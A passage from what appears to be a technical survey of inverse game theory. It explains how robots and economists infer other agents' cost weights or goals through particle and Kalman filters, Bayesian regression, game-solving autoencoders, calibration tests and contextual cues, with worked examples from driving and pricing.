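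Solving a three-agent game from scratch took 50 milliseconds on average, and updating an earlier solution took just under 2. Updating fifty particles therefore took about 0.1 seconds, which was barely fast enough. With five agents, an update took 131 milliseconds, and a planning step with 150 particles took up to 19.7 seconds. Merging and eliminating particles brought the average down to 3.2 seconds. All of this ran on a single processor thread, but the particles do not depend on each other, so several processors could update them in parallel.

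In 100 simulated crossings, the filter predicted the middle of its ten-second horizon, when the agents settle who goes first, better than a predictor that picked an equilibrium at random. When the robot followed the inferred equilibrium, costs fell for every agent. The simulated people always agreed on one equilibrium of exactly the game that the robot assumed, which real pedestrians may not do. Peters and colleagues suggested inferring objectives as a later extension.

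*MultiNash-PF* (2024) uses fewer particles by steering them towards probable regions before assigning each its share of the probability, which also makes it less likely that a few particles will hold all of it. It searches for the equilibria of a known game too, so each particle is a trajectory, not a guess about an agent's aims.

### A few well-placed guesses

A Kalman filter keeps only a mean and a covariance, so its belief is always a Gaussian. The *unscented Kalman filter* estimates how the game's solution changes with θ by solving the game at a few values of θ placed symmetrically around the mean. It usually uses 2n + 1 points for n hidden parameters, so two parameters require solving five games. LUCIDGames, a method from 2021, applies this filter to inverse games and can update its estimates of other agents' cost functions while a robot is planning.

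In the two-agent example, suppose the belief about g₂ has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the sensor is the same as before. The filter solves the game for goals of 1, 2 and 3 and gets positions of 0.67, 1.33 and 2, so raising the goal by one unit moves agent 2 by two thirds of a unit. The predicted position has a variance of 4/9 from the uncertain goal plus 0.25 from the sensor, or 0.694 in total, and its covariance with the goal is 2/3. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the *gain*, 0.96, which is how far the estimated goal should move for each unit of difference between the observed and predicted positions.

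The observer measures 1.9, which is 0.57 more than predicted, so the mean rises by 0.96 × 0.57 to 2.54. The variance falls from 1 to 1 − 0.96 × 2/3 = 0.36, so the standard deviation is 0.6. Because the response in this game is linear in g₂, the posterior after three games is exact. A particle filter would have needed hundreds of particles to come close.

The drawback is that a Gaussian has only one peak. If a driver may be going straight or turning left, that peak falls between the two destinations. A network trained with a squared-error loss makes the same mistake. The filter also still solves several games for each update, which Liu and colleagues count as a computational burden.

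### Regression on the optimality equation

An observer who can measure every state and action does not have to solve any games. In *Online Bayesian Learning of Agent Behavior in Differential Games*, Bianchin, Lefringhausen and Hirche make the inference a linear regression. They assume that the agents follow feedback strategies in a game with no fixed end. Agent i's *value function* Vᵢ(x) is the total cost it will still pay from state x onwards if everybody keeps to those strategies. At an equilibrium, the cost that the agent pays at any moment must equal the rate at which its remaining cost falls:

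Qᵢ(x) + uᵢᵀRᵢuᵢ + ∇Vᵢ(x)·ẋ = 0.

Here Qᵢ is the cost of being in state x, Rᵢ holds the weights on the agent's own actions uᵢ, and ẋ is the rate at which the state changes. Control engineers call this the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation. The other agents enter through ẋ, since their actions move the state too. A second equation requires the agent's action to be the best one available:

2Rᵢuᵢ + gᵢ(x)ᵀ∇Vᵢ(x) = 0,

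where gᵢ(x) describes how the agent's action moves the state.

A game with one state variable shows how the two equations reveal an objective. Two agents push the state x towards zero, with ẋ = u₁ + u₂. Agent 1's running cost is qx² + u₁², and its value function has the form px². An observer sees x = 1, u₁ = −0.5 and ẋ = −1. The second equation becomes 2 × (−0.5) + 2p = 0, so p = 0.5. The first becomes q + 0.25 + 2 × 0.5 × (−1) = 0, so q = 0.75. An observer who left out the other agent's push would use ẋ = −0.5 and get q = 0.25, a third of the true value.

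For larger games, Bianchin and colleagues write Vᵢ and Qᵢ as weighted sums of known functions, such as powers of the state variables. Both equations are then linear in the unknown weights W, and each measurement gives

y = ΦW + η,

where the measurements determine the vector y and the matrix Φ, and η is a Gaussian error with covariance Σ. The error term covers imperfect approximation, imperfect measurement of ẋ, and agents that are not quite optimal. To remove the scale ambiguity, the team fixes one entry of Rᵢ in advance.

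If the prior is Gaussian, the posterior stays Gaussian. With a current mean m and covariance S, a new measurement updates them by

K = SΦᵀ(ΦSΦᵀ + Σ)⁻¹

m_new = m + K(y − Φm)

S_new = (I − KΦ)S(I − KΦ)ᵀ + KΣKᵀ.

The matrix K is the gain, which has the same role as the 0.96 above, and y − Φm is the surprise. The computer needs only the latest measurement and the previous posterior, so it can discard older data. If the behaviour leaves some combination of weights undetermined, Φ multiplies that combination by zero and the update leaves its variance as it was in the prior. A single Gaussian can therefore represent a trade-off between weights as a long thin ellipse, but it cannot represent a choice between two separate destinations.

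One weakness of the regression form is that measured velocities appear inside Φ, so any error in them is multiplied by the weights being estimated. The model treats all errors as if they were added at the end, which is reasonable when they are small. Like residual minimisation, the method also needs every agent's actions, which a car's camera does not measure.

The main test is a simulated game with four state variables and two controls for each player. Bianchin and colleagues drew the true weights at random around nominal values and built the prior from the same values and variances, so the prior was correct by design. The players steered the system to three targets in turn, with a measurement every 0.01 seconds. The estimated weights converged quickly to the true ones, and the uncertainty shrank first for the weights that the motion affected most.

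The team then made forecasts from only the first 30 measurements, a third of a second of play. They drew 10,000 sets of weights from the posterior and simulated six seconds of the game with each. The average forecast stayed close to the player's true actions, and the range of forecasts widened where the player was harder to predict.

They also computed an envelope around the simulated trajectories, with an upper and a lower limit for each state variable at every moment. Their theorem gives 99% confidence that a new trajectory drawn from the posterior has at most a 5.31% probability of leaving the envelope. A useful bound takes so many simulations because the envelope has about 480 limits. The bound applies only to trajectories drawn from the posterior, so it guarantees nothing about the real agent. An agent whose objective lies in the tails of the posterior, or who does not play an equilibrium,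 may leave the envelope at any time.

In a second test, a simulated human and robot share control of one variable, and the influence of each depends on the variable's current value. After 500 measurements, the estimated value functions closely matched the true ones in the states the system had visited, and the uncertainty stayed appropriately large elsewhere. The team left tests with people to future work.

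### An autoencoder with a game inside

To get samples from a posterior with several peaks without solving hundreds of games, Liu and colleagues train neural networks in advance. Their method is a variant of the *variational autoencoder*, a pair of networks that learns to compress data into a few random numbers and to rebuild the data from them. The conversion of random numbers into data has three stages:

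- A list of 16 numbers, z, comes from a standard Gaussian distribution. The list is called the *latent variable* and has no physical meaning.
- A network called the *decoder* turns z into game parameters θ, such as the other driver's goal at the intersection.
- A differentiable game solver, working as a last layer without adjustable parameters, turns θ into an equilibrium trajectory. Adding sensor noise to it gives a simulated observation.

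The first two stages define the prior. Drawing z at random and decoding it gives a random θ, and the decoder can shape the distribution of θ freely. For example, the decoder θ = 10 + 4 tanh(5z) turns a bell curve into a distribution with two peaks, and about 85% of its outputs fall within one unit of 6 or 14.

A second network, the *encoder*, takes an observed window y (15 time steps of both cars' positions and headings) and outputs the mean and covariance of a Gaussian over z. This Gaussian, q(z | y), approximates the true posterior over z, which can't be computed directly. Decoding samples from q gives samples of θ, which can form two clusters even though q has only one peak.

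Training would ideally choose the decoder that makes the recorded data most probable, but that again requires the intractable integral. Jain and colleagues give the standard way round it, which is to maximise a lower bound on the log-probability of each window:

log p(y) ≥ E[ log p(y | z) + log p(z) − log q(z | y) ],

where E is the average over values of z drawn from q(z | y). The difference between the two sides is exactly the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q to the true posterior over z, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Raising the bound therefore makes the data more probable, or the approximation better, or both.

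The first term in the bound rewards a θ whose equilibrium matches the observed motion. The other two together are a penalty for moving q away from the standard Gaussian. If z is a single number and q has mean μ and standard deviation s, the penalty is

½(μ² + s² − 1 − ln s²).

For example, narrowing the belief to μ = 1 and s = 0.1 adds a penalty of 2.3 units. Training makes the encoder do this only if the better fit raises the log-likelihood by at least 2.3 units. If many values of θ explain a window equally well, narrowing the belief doesn't improve the fit, so training favours the prior. The network therefore learns to represent uncertainty without training examples of it.

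One training step goes as follows:

1. Take a recorded window y and run the encoder to get the mean μ and a matrix L, where LLᵀ is the covariance.
2. Draw a list ε of standard Gaussian random numbers and set z = μ + Lε.
3. Run the decoder to turn z into θ.
4. Solve the game for θ.
5. Compare the equilibrium with the window, add the penalty, and pass the gradient back through the solver to adjust both networks.

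Writing z as μ + Lε in the second step separates the random ε from μ and L, which the encoder controls, so the gradient can pass through the random draw. The solver's gradient comes from the implicit function theorem, as in gradient descent on θ.

The recorded trajectories are enough for these steps, without the other driver's true goal, because the decoder can influence the predicted motion only by putting numbers into the goal's place in the cost function. The internal numbers of an ordinary autoencoder would not represent a goal in this way.

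For the intersection, Liu and colleagues simulated 560 encounters and cut them into 34,600 windows. Training took 14 hours and made 100 passes over the windows, or about 3.5 million games at one game per window.

After training, inference doesn't require solving any games. The solver comes after θ in the chain and is used only in training, to compare θ with the data. To get a posterior, the computer runs the encoder once, draws as many values of z as it needs, and decodes them. Drawing 1,000 samples took about 7 milliseconds, whereas solving 1,000 two-car games with the batch solver above would take about 0.43 seconds, some 60 times as long. With three other drivers at the intersection, the network updated the posterior about 150 times a second. The planner still solves games to choose the robot's actions, but only after inference is finished.

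In the intersection tests, the samples first formed two clusters, one for going straight and one for turning left, and then shrank to one cluster as the driver began to turn. A planner that used the samples collided far less often than one that used best-fitting goals. Jain and colleagues later extended the networks to read camera images as well.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the method is approximate. The two networks train together, so if the encoder's Gaussian cannot match the true posterior over z, the error also distorts the prior that the decoder learns. The networks also have the usual limits of amortised inference, because they were trained on one game, with a fixed number of agents, using one set of scenes.

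### A follower stuck behind another car

The posterior at the intersection is hard to judge by eye, so Liu and colleagues also built a test with one hidden number. Two cars drive along a single lane. The front car always drives at its preferred speed, which the observer knows. The hidden number is the rear driver's desired speed. If it is higher than the front car's speed, the rear car must slow down to avoid a collision.

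In the simulated data, the front car's speed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20 metres per second. The distribution of the rear driver's desired speed has two peaks of equal size, at 6 and 14 metres per second, each with a standard deviation of 1. The networks trained on 20,000 observations, each containing 15 steps of both cars' speeds but no desired speeds. The decoder learned a two-peaked prior that closely matched the true distribution.

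This worked because the front cars' speeds varied. A driver who wants to go at 14 can do so only behind a faster car. That happens in about 30% of the simulated trials, and those trials reveal the upper peak. If every front car had driven at 4, nearly all the rear cars would have too, and no method could have learned the two peaks from their speeds.

The network returned a narrow posterior at the correct speed when the front car was faster than the rear driver wanted to go, and a wide posterior with two peaks, similar to the prior, when the front car held the rear car below that speed. In the second case, every desired speed above the front car's explains the motion equally well, so an estimator that returns only the best fit gives a result that depends on the initial guess.

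An idealised calculation, not part of the published test, shows how wide the posterior should be. It assumes that a blocked car settles at exactly the speed of the car in front, and that the observer sees only this steady speed. If both cars are travelling at speed s, the observer learns only that the rear driver wants to go at s or faster. Bayes' rule then multiplies the weight of each peak by the share of it that lies above s, and rescales the weights to sum to one.

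| Speed of both cars (m/s) | Share of the slow peak above this speed | Posterior probability of the slow peak | Posterior probability of the fast peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.977 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 0.023 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.00003 | 0.00003 | 0.99997 |

When a driver is blocked at 4 metres per second, the observer learns almost nothing, since nearly everyone wants to go faster than that. At 10, a driver from the slow group would have to want a speed four standard deviations above that group's average, so the driver almost certainly belongs to the fast group. Being blocked can therefore be informative, though the desired speed is still uncertain within the fast group's range of roughly 12 to 16 metres per second.

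A network that always returned the prior for a blocked car would be right in the first row and badly wrong in the last row. The published plots, which cover a few selected trials, show that the posterior widens when it should, but not whether its width is correct.

### Checking the learned posterior

A posterior is *calibrated* if, in the long run, its 90% regions contain the true value 90% of the time, and likewise at other levels. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) measures this with *expected coverage*. A method whose 90% regions contain the true value only 70% of the time is overconfident, and one whose 90% regions contain it 98% of the time is too cautious. The paper cites earlier findings that common neural methods for this kind of inference can be overconfident unless researchers take special care.

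The autoencoder is at risk because its training minimises the divergence from q to the true posterior over z, which is large when q puts probability where the true posterior has almost none. Suppose the true posterior over z has two equal peaks, far apart. A Gaussian that covers only one peak has a divergence of just ln 2, or about 0.69. A Gaussian that covers both must also spread over the empty gap between them, so its divergence is larger. The approximation therefore tends to leave out a peak. The decoder can prevent this by arranging θ so that the posterior over z has only one peak. The two clusters at the intersection suggest that it did so there, but nothing guarantees it.

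A test called simulation-based calibration would reveal such a fault. *From Mice to Trains* (2026) explains that if the true parameters come from the prior and the data from the model, the true value should look like one more draw from the inferred posterior. On the highway, a researcher would draw a desired speed from the prior, simulate the two cars, take 1,000 samples from the network, and record what fraction of them lie below the true speed. Over many repetitions, the fractions should spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they cluster at both ends, the posteriors are too narrow, and if they cluster in the middle, the posteriors are too wide.

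An estimator that ignores the data and always returns the prior would pass the test. *From Mice to Trains* therefore also reports how much the posterior narrows compared with the prior and how closely its estimates match the true parameters.

Averaging over all the trials can also hide faults. A network might be overconfident about blocked cars and too cautious about free ones, and the two errors could cancel out. *Posterior SBC* (2025) instead checks calibration for the observed data. It draws parameters from the posterior for that data rather than from the prior, simulates further data from them, and tests whether the inference recovers the parameters correctly. In one case study, this check found a problem that the ordinary test missed even after many repetitions. It also works for amortised inference, for which practical tools had been lacking. It would show whether a robot's belief is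 trustworthy in its current situation, but repeating the inference on so many simulated games would take too long on the road.

If a test reveals a fault, the researcher can correct the regions without retraining the network. *Variational Inference with Coverage Guarantees in Simulation-Based Inference* (Patel, McNamara and colleagues, 2023) uses *conformal prediction*, which sets the size of a region by checking it on held-out simulations. If the network's 90% regions contain the true value in only 70% of these simulations, the method enlarges the regions until they contain it in 90%. Given several trained networks, it picks the one whose corrected regions are smallest. The guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over all observations but may not hold for a subset of them, such as those of blocked cars.

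Neither Liu and colleagues nor Jain and colleagues report a coverage or rank test. Their evidence is the match between the learned and true priors on the highway, posteriors from individual trials, and how well a planner drove when it used the samples. Good driving is weak evidence of calibration, because a planner may drive well as long as the samples include a left turn, even if they give it a probability of 30% instead of 50%. Coverage and rank tests would take little computation for the highway game. It has only one hidden number, so a researcher could solve the game for 200 desired speeds and compare the network's posterior with a nearly exact one.

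All these checks need the true parameters, so they would work for the simulated driving tests but not for real traffic, where the drivers' true cost weights are unknown. With real traffic, a researcher could still test the predicted motion by solving the game for each posterior sample and counting how often the driver's later path falls inside the predicted 90% region. That would not show whether the inferred weights are right, since different weights can produce the same path.

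## Using the scene as well as the behaviour

A car that has just come into view has no interaction history. Every value of θ explains an empty window equally well, so an observer who relies on behaviour alone is left with the prior. Context is available from the first camera frame. With context c, Bayes' rule becomes

p(θ | y, c) ∝ p(y | θ, c) p(θ | c).

The scene, c, appears in two places on the right-hand side of Bayes' rule. A road layout, a speed limit or the level of demand in a market belongs in the likelihood, p(y | θ, c), because it changes the game. For example, a driver with the same weights moves differently on a different road. A turn signal or the type of vehicle belongs in the prior, p(θ | c), because it changes which objectives are probable but not the game itself. A map can belong in both, since it shows the lanes and the driver's possible destinations.

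Until the car moves, the observer can infer the driver's objective only from the context, using p(θ | c). Suppose left turns and straight crossings are equally common, 90% of drivers turning left signal, and 5% of those going straight signal left by mistake. A left signal then raises the probability of a left turn from 50% to about 95%.

Movement can supply as much evidence as the signal, but only later. Position readings can't distinguish the two possible paths while they coincide. Once the paths are a metre apart, each reading from a sensor whose error has a standard deviation of half a metre adds 2 on average to the logarithm of the odds for the true path. The signal adds 2.9, the logarithm of 18, so two readings, taken over a fifth of a second, outweigh it. The signal is therefore most useful before the paths separate, which is also when the ego agent has to decide whether to yield.

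### Weights that depend on the map

A network that infers cost weights from agents' histories can also take the scene as input. *Energy-based Potential Games for Joint Motion Forecasting and Control* (Diehl, Klosek and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version for traffic. Its network takes the past positions of all agents and a map, and outputs several candidate sets of goals and cost weights, each with a probability. A solver then minimises the potential function for every set in parallel. Adding the game to several existing networks improved their forecasts in two simulations and on two real driving datasets. Because it is a potential game, the model requires any two drivers to care equally about keeping apart.

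The forward–inverse framework of Liu, Niu and colleagues does without that restriction and lets agents follow feedback strategies. Each agent's cost is a weighted sum of four terms:

- the squared distance to its goal
- a collision term, which grows as other agents come closer
- the squared distance by which it strays over the edge of its lane
- control effort.

The network outputs the four weights, all positive. A recurrent unit summarises one second (ten steps) of each agent's motion, and a small separate network encodes the map, which can include road boundaries and traffic lights. An attention layer combines each agent's summary with its neighbours' summaries and the encoded map, and the last layer turns the result into the weights. If there is no map, the network receives zeros in its place.

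Liu, Niu and colleagues trained it on 500 demonstrations, with 30 alternative trajectories for each, all starting from the same state as the demonstration. They use the *maximum-entropy* model, in which the probability of a trajectory is proportional to exp(−R), where R is its total weighted cost. As in a quantal response equilibrium, cheaper options are more likely but not certain. For a demonstration ζ with alternatives ζⱼ, the loss is

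R(ζ) + log Σⱼ exp(−R(ζⱼ)).

The loss is low when the demonstration has a low cost compared with the alternatives. Its gradient with respect to the weights is the demonstration's four terms minus the average terms of the alternatives, with lower-cost alternatives counting for more. Suppose there are only two terms, and the demonstration scores 5 on the goal term and 1 on the collision term. One alternative scores 4 and 3, and the other scores 6 and 1. If both weights are 1, the alternatives cost 7 each, so they count equally and average 5 and 2. The demonstrator did no better than average on the goal but kept further from the other agents, so training raises the collision weight and leaves the goal weight unchanged.

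The team generates the alternatives before training, so no training step has to solve a game, which saves a great deal of computation compared with training through a solver. However, the loss does not require the demonstration to be an equilibrium under the inferred weights. The method uses the equilibrium condition only when the forward solver plans with those weights.

A second term in the loss, multiplied by 0.1, penalises violations of physical rules, measured by the collision and lane terms. The published formula averages this penalty over the demonstrations, whose collision and lane terms do not depend on the weights, so as written it would not affect training. But the results change with the penalty's strength, so the program presumably applies it to trajectories that depend on the weights. In the merging test, removing the penalty led to 2 collisions, compared with none at the default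 setting. Making it a hundred times stronger raised the trajectory error from 11.0 to 13.7.

The forward solver also keeps each agent close to a reference strategy, to allow for people who do not optimise perfectly. The strength of this pull rises from 0.5 in open space to 5 right next to another agent or an obstacle.

The tests cover a five-car merge from a ramp and a task in which agents swap places. Each cell below gives the number of collisions, then the average distance between the reconstructed and true positions, over 50 trials.

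| Method | Swap, 2 agents | Swap, 4 agents | Swap, 20 agents | Merge, 5 cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full framework | 0; 0.13 | 2; 3.21 | 4; 18.63 | 0; 11.03 |
| Framework with a constant pull | 0; 0.13 | 3; 3.86 | 6; 20.17 | 1; 12.31 |
| Framework with weights from gradient descent | 2; 0.12 | 2; 5.32 | 8; 24.71 | 2; 13.37 |
| KLGame (constant pull, simpler network, no map) | 0; 0.15 | 3; 3.27 | 7; 21.35 | 2; 13.20 |
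| Open-loop game solver | 0; 0.12 | 6; 7.25 | 15; 32.44 | 3; 16.09 |
| Constant-velocity prediction, then planning | 0; 0.12 | 2; 5.22 | 12; 28.92 | 6; 15.26 |

With two agents the choice of method makes little difference, and with four the full framework and KLGame are nearly tied. The framework is clearly ahead in the merge and with 20 agents, although its trajectory errors there are large too.

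It is hard to tell how much of that lead comes from the map. The swapping task has no lanes, so only the merge really tests the map's effect, and no variant of the framework keeps the network but removes the map. The closest comparison is between KLGame and the framework with a constant pull, which differ mainly in the network and its inputs. The richer network lowers the merge error from 13.2 to 12.3 but slightly raises the parameter error, from 0.92 to 1.03.

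The parameter errors need to be read with caution. Liu, Niu and colleagues define them as one minus the cosine of the angle between the true and estimated weights. With positive weights, this error cannot exceed 1, but some of the reported values are above 6, so they must be on a different scale.

The team generated the demonstrations for the simulated tests with their own forward solver, which they list as a limitation. They also trained the framework on human demonstrations recorded with a joystick, then ran it on two small wheeled robots sharing a floor with a person. Planning took an average of 35 milliseconds per step, out of the 100 available.

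### A camera image beside the trajectory

A map enters the game through handwritten terms such as the lane penalty, but nobody can write down how a car's appearance relates to its driver's destination. Jain and colleagues add images to the autoencoder that contains a game solver, so that a network can learn such links from recordings. They give the examples of sports cars, which may be more likely to drive aggressively, and trucks, which tend to stay in the right lane.

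Each training example pairs a 15-step window of both cars' motion with one overhead image, taken at the end of the window. DINOv3, a pretrained vision network, converts the image to 768 numbers. The encoder takes these together with the trajectory and outputs a Gaussian over the latent variable z, which now has 64 numbers instead of 16. Two decoders take z as input. The first outputs the other driver's goal, which the game solver turns into a trajectory as before, and the second reconstructs the image observation.

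The part of the training objective that rewards a good fit therefore splits in two:

log p(y | z) = log p(trajectory | z) + log p(image | z).

The model can score well on both the image and the motion only if z captures what they have in common. If blue cars usually turn left, the values of z that reproduce a blue car will also decode to a goal on the left, and the model learns this without labels linking colour to goal. When a new car appears, the model can form a posterior over its goal from the image alone.

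Jain and colleagues tested this in CARLA, a driving simulator with photorealistic images, at the same intersection as before. They ran 500 simulations with the image network and 500 with a network trained on trajectories alone. Both sets used the same planner, which weighed the two possible goals.

In one experiment, the other car's colour indicated its intent, as a turn signal would. Half the cars were blue and turned left, and half were red and went straight. When a left-turning car reached the intersection first, the collision rate was 0.0% if the network used images and 1.57% if it used only trajectories. When the ego car arrived first, neither version collided. In one run, the trajectory-only network recognised the left turn so late that the planner had already committed to passing on the right, and the car had to brake hard. With images, the ego car also steered much less when the other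 car went straight, because it did not have to allow for a turn.

In the other experiment, colour was uninformative and vehicle type was a partial clue to whether a vehicle would turn left. A fifth of the vehicles were trucks, which could not turn left because of a height limit, and the cars turned left half the time. An observer who cannot tell cars from trucks should therefore start at 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% for a left turn. Seeing a truck lowers this to zero, and seeing a car raises it only to 50%. For left-turning cars, the collision rate was 0.58% with images and 1.73% without. The image network predicted immediately that the trucks would go straight, whereas the trajectory-only planner kept steering away from each one until it had passed.

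The safety evidence is weaker than the percentages make it look. Collision rates of 0.58% and 1.73% match one and three collisions in 173 runs, and 1.57% matches two in 127, so the differences could easily be due to chance. The reduction in steering is better supported, because every run contributes to it and because it is what one would expect from the probabilities.

### One set of weights for many scenes

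The networks above allow the weights themselves to change from scene to scene. Economists more often assume the opposite, that each player has one fixed set of weights and that the context changes the game around it. All the scenes can then contribute to a single estimate. The usual form is

Uᵢ(x, s; θᵢ) = θᵢ · φᵢ(x, s),

where Uᵢ is player i's utility (a cost with the sign reversed), x is everybody's actions, s is the context, and φᵢ is a list of known features. Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan (2026), in *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria*, call the task contextual inverse game learning.

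Maddux, Pagan and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Driven Behaviour Estimation in Parametric Games*, apply this to two firms that compete on price. The demand for firm 1's product is

θ₀ + θ₁p₁ + θ₂p₂ + θ₃s,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices and s is an economic indicator such as the season. The firm's utility is its revenue, p₁ times demand. For each observed context, they compare the firm's actual price with 129 alternatives on a grid. Under the right weights, no alternative would have earned more. If the firms are not perfectly rational, some alternative might have earned up to ε more. A linear program finds the smallest ε that works for all contexts at once, along with the whole set of weights that achieve it.

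In a simulation with 50 contexts, the set contained the true weights. An older method, which returns a single estimate, also explained every price perfectly, but its weights were wrong.

Firm 1 sets its price where the derivative of its revenue is zero, so θ₀ + 2θ₁p₁ + θ₂p₂ + θ₃s = 0. Both equilibrium prices are linear in s, so all 50 observations of (p₁, p₂, s) lie on one straight line. Two of them contain all the information, while three weights are still unknown after setting θ₂ = 1 to fix the scale. The true values in the simulation were θ₀ = 2, θ₁ = −2.4 and θ₃ = 2, but 0.71, −1.2 and 0.71 would produce exactly the same prices for firm 1. A second indicator that affects only the rival's demand would determine the weights, because the observations would then spread over a plane.

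When many sets of weights fit the data, one still has to be chosen. Cui, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Game Theory: An Incenter-Based Approach*, propose the *incenter*. Because the scale of the weights is arbitrary, the weights that fit form a cone, and only directions within it matter. Each observed pair of context and equilibrium contributes some of the cone's walls. The incenter is the direction that makes the largest angle with the nearest wall. Suppose there are two weights and the data show only that their ratio lies between 0.5 and 2. These ratios are directions of about 27 and 63 degrees, so the incenter is at 45 degrees, a ratio of 1. A slight error in the data could rule out 0.5, but only a large error could rule out 1.

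The definition requires the cone to have an interior. If players can vary their actions continuously and no limit binds, each observation gives an equation instead of an inequality, and the cone can lose its interior. Cui and colleagues therefore also give a loss function that works both in this case and when players are not quite in equilibrium. An extension adds prior knowledge about the game's structure by assuming monotonicity, a condition that many market models satisfy.

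They tested the method on three games, using 500 contexts for training and 500 new ones for testing. In the two market games, they repeated this for 50 random sets of true weights. The errors are average distances between the normalised true and estimated weight vectors.

| Game | Incenter with monotonicity | Best of the other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Two firms choosing prices | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| Three firms choosing quantities | 0.56 | 1.09 |

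In the quantity game, the incenter's predictions for the new contexts were off by 1.2 on average, compared with 3.2 for the best alternative. The third game used a 76-link road network based on the city of Sioux Falls. The other methods could not handle it, so the incenter was compared only with random weights, and it easily outperformed them.

The estimates are better but still rough. If the vectors have length 1, an error of 0.66 corresponds to an angle of nearly 40 degrees. The pricing game has a single context number, like the one above, so part of that error comes from ambiguity that no method could remove. In the quantity game, a typical firm produces about 2.7 units under the published settings, so a prediction error of 1.2 across three firms is not small, especially for data without noise.

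### When a cue changes its meaning

Suppose colour predicts intent perfectly in the training data, but the link reverses after deployment, so that blue cars go straight and red cars turn left. The game has not changed, but the observer's p(θ | c) is now wrong, and the observer cannot correct for this when it has no history.

A cue can do harm without reversing. Suppose it pointed to the right goal 90% of the time in training, and the observer trusts it at that level. If forecasts are scored by the average logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, following the cue becomes worse than guessing 50% once its reliability falls below about 73%. A cue that is right 70% of the time is still informative, but an observer who trusts it at 90% is confidently wrong too often.

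Context that changes the game is safer, as long as the model gives it the right role. If a lane closes, the solver computes a new equilibrium without relying on a learned association. The two-agent example shows how a model can give context the wrong role. Suppose agent 2's goal is 3 + s for some signal s, with w₂ = 1, and in every training scene agent 1's goal is 0 when s = 0 and 6 when s = 1. Agent 2 then stops at 2 when s = 0 and at 4.67 when s = 1. An observer that assumes agent 2 ignores agent 1 and has a goal of 2 + 2.67s fits both scenes perfectly. But when s = 1 and agent 1's goal is 0, that observer predicts 4.67, while agent 2 stops at 2.67.

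The truck experiment has the same weakness. The height limit applies to one road, and the game could have included it as a constraint on tall vehicles. Instead, the network learned that trucks go straight, so it would presumably still rule out left turns for trucks at an intersection without a height limit.

No inverse-game study appears to have measured what happens when the meaning of a cue reverses. Jain and colleagues drew the intents in their CARLA tests in the same way as in the training data. Feik and colleagues and Cui and colleagues tested on new contexts drawn from the same distribution as the training contexts. An easy test would be to swap the two colours in the simulator and run the trained network again. A Bayesian observer would recover once the motion contradicted the colour, unless the colour had made it completely certain of the intent. The network's response is hard to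 predict because its training data contained no blue car going straight.

The closest work on games is *LoRD* (Diehl, Karkus and colleagues, 2024), which adapts trained driving models to new places. One of the models is the 2023 network that reads a map and outputs cost weights. The team trained it on recordings from six German highway sites, then adapted it to a seventh with about a ninth as much data. They added a small layer that learns corrections to the predicted weights, goals and starting plans, and mixed old data with the new so that the model would not forget the original sites. This reduced forgetting by up to 23% compared with ordinary retraining. A different model went from Boston and Pittsburgh to Singapore, where traffic keeps left, and its driving score there was about 10% better than with ordinary retraining. Both figures measure how well a model adapts using data from the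 new place, which a robot that meets the change unprepared does not yet have.

Studies without a game have tested broken cues directly. *Towards Robust and Adaptive Motion Forecasting* (2021) gives trajectory predictors an artificial input that is correlated with how sharply people's paths curve, then makes that input stronger at test time than in training. In the test case it shows, two standard predictors wrongly forecast an abrupt slowdown, although the past motion was identical. A predictor trained to rely only on relationships that hold across several training environments stayed much closer to the truth. *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (2024) applies the same principle to inferring objectives. It finds that pooling demonstrations from different experts under one label introduces spurious correlations into the reward, and that requiring the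 reward to hold across the experts reduces them. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) provides test tasks of this kind, such as fetching a key that is usually yellow in training but can be any colour afterwards. All three studies concern single learners, so they show that the danger is real but not how large it is in a game.

An observer can also limit how much a cue counts. Suppose the ego agent allows a 10% chance that colour means nothing at this intersection. It then gives a blue car a 95% probability of turning left instead of 100%. If the car is actually going straight, two readings from the sensor described at the start, taken when the paths are a metre apart, would usually be enough to make that the more likely explanation. When the cue does work, the ego agent still gives the wrong goal a 5% probability until the car begins to turn.

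## When the other agents are learning too

In a forward game, every agent plans as if it knew every agent's parameters. An ego agent that infers θ by solving such games therefore assumes that the other agent already knows the ego agent's objective. Two strangers who meet at an intersection don't know each other's objectives, so each acts on a guess.

The two agents on a line show how the assumption can lead to error. Agent 1's goal is 0, agent 2's goal is 3, and w₂ = 1. Agent 2 wrongly believes that agent 1's goal is 6, so it solves the wrong game and stops at x₂ = (2 × 3 + 6)/3 = 4. Agent 1 knows that w₂ = 1 and assumes that agent 2 knows agent 1's goal, so it inverts the usual formula and infers g₂ = (3 × 4 − 0)/2 = 6, twice the true value. In general, if agent 2 believes that agent 1's goal is b, agent 1 infers g₂ + (b − g₁)/2, so its error is half of agent 2's.

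The agents now play several rounds. Each assumes its partner is informed and, after each round, re-estimates from the partner's latest position. Agent 1 happens to start with the right estimate.

| Round | Agent 1's estimate of g₂ | Agent 2's estimate of g₁ | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 3.75 | 0 | 1.25 | 2 |

The error passes back and forth between the agents and halves each time, so here the estimates eventually settle. With other weights, the error can grow. If agent 1 had a weight of 3 on being near agent 2, and agent 2 had a weight of −0.8 because it wanted to get away, every two rounds would multiply the error by −3. Smaller corrections after each round would make the estimates converge in that game, but learning would be slower.

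*When Shall I Be Empathetic?* (2020) used two simulated cars at an uncontrolled intersection to study when it helps to allow for the other agent's ignorance. The benefit was large when the cars' shared beliefs were completely wrong, for example when both drivers were aggressive and each believed that neither was.

### Tracking the other agent's estimate

If agent 1 knew that agent 2 believed agent 1's goal to be 6, it would correctly compute g₂ = (3 × 4 − 6)/2 = 3. Agent 1 cannot observe this belief, but agent 2 learns from agent 1's actions, which agent 1 knows. Agent 1 can therefore work out the belief if it knows agent 2's initial belief and how agent 2 learns.

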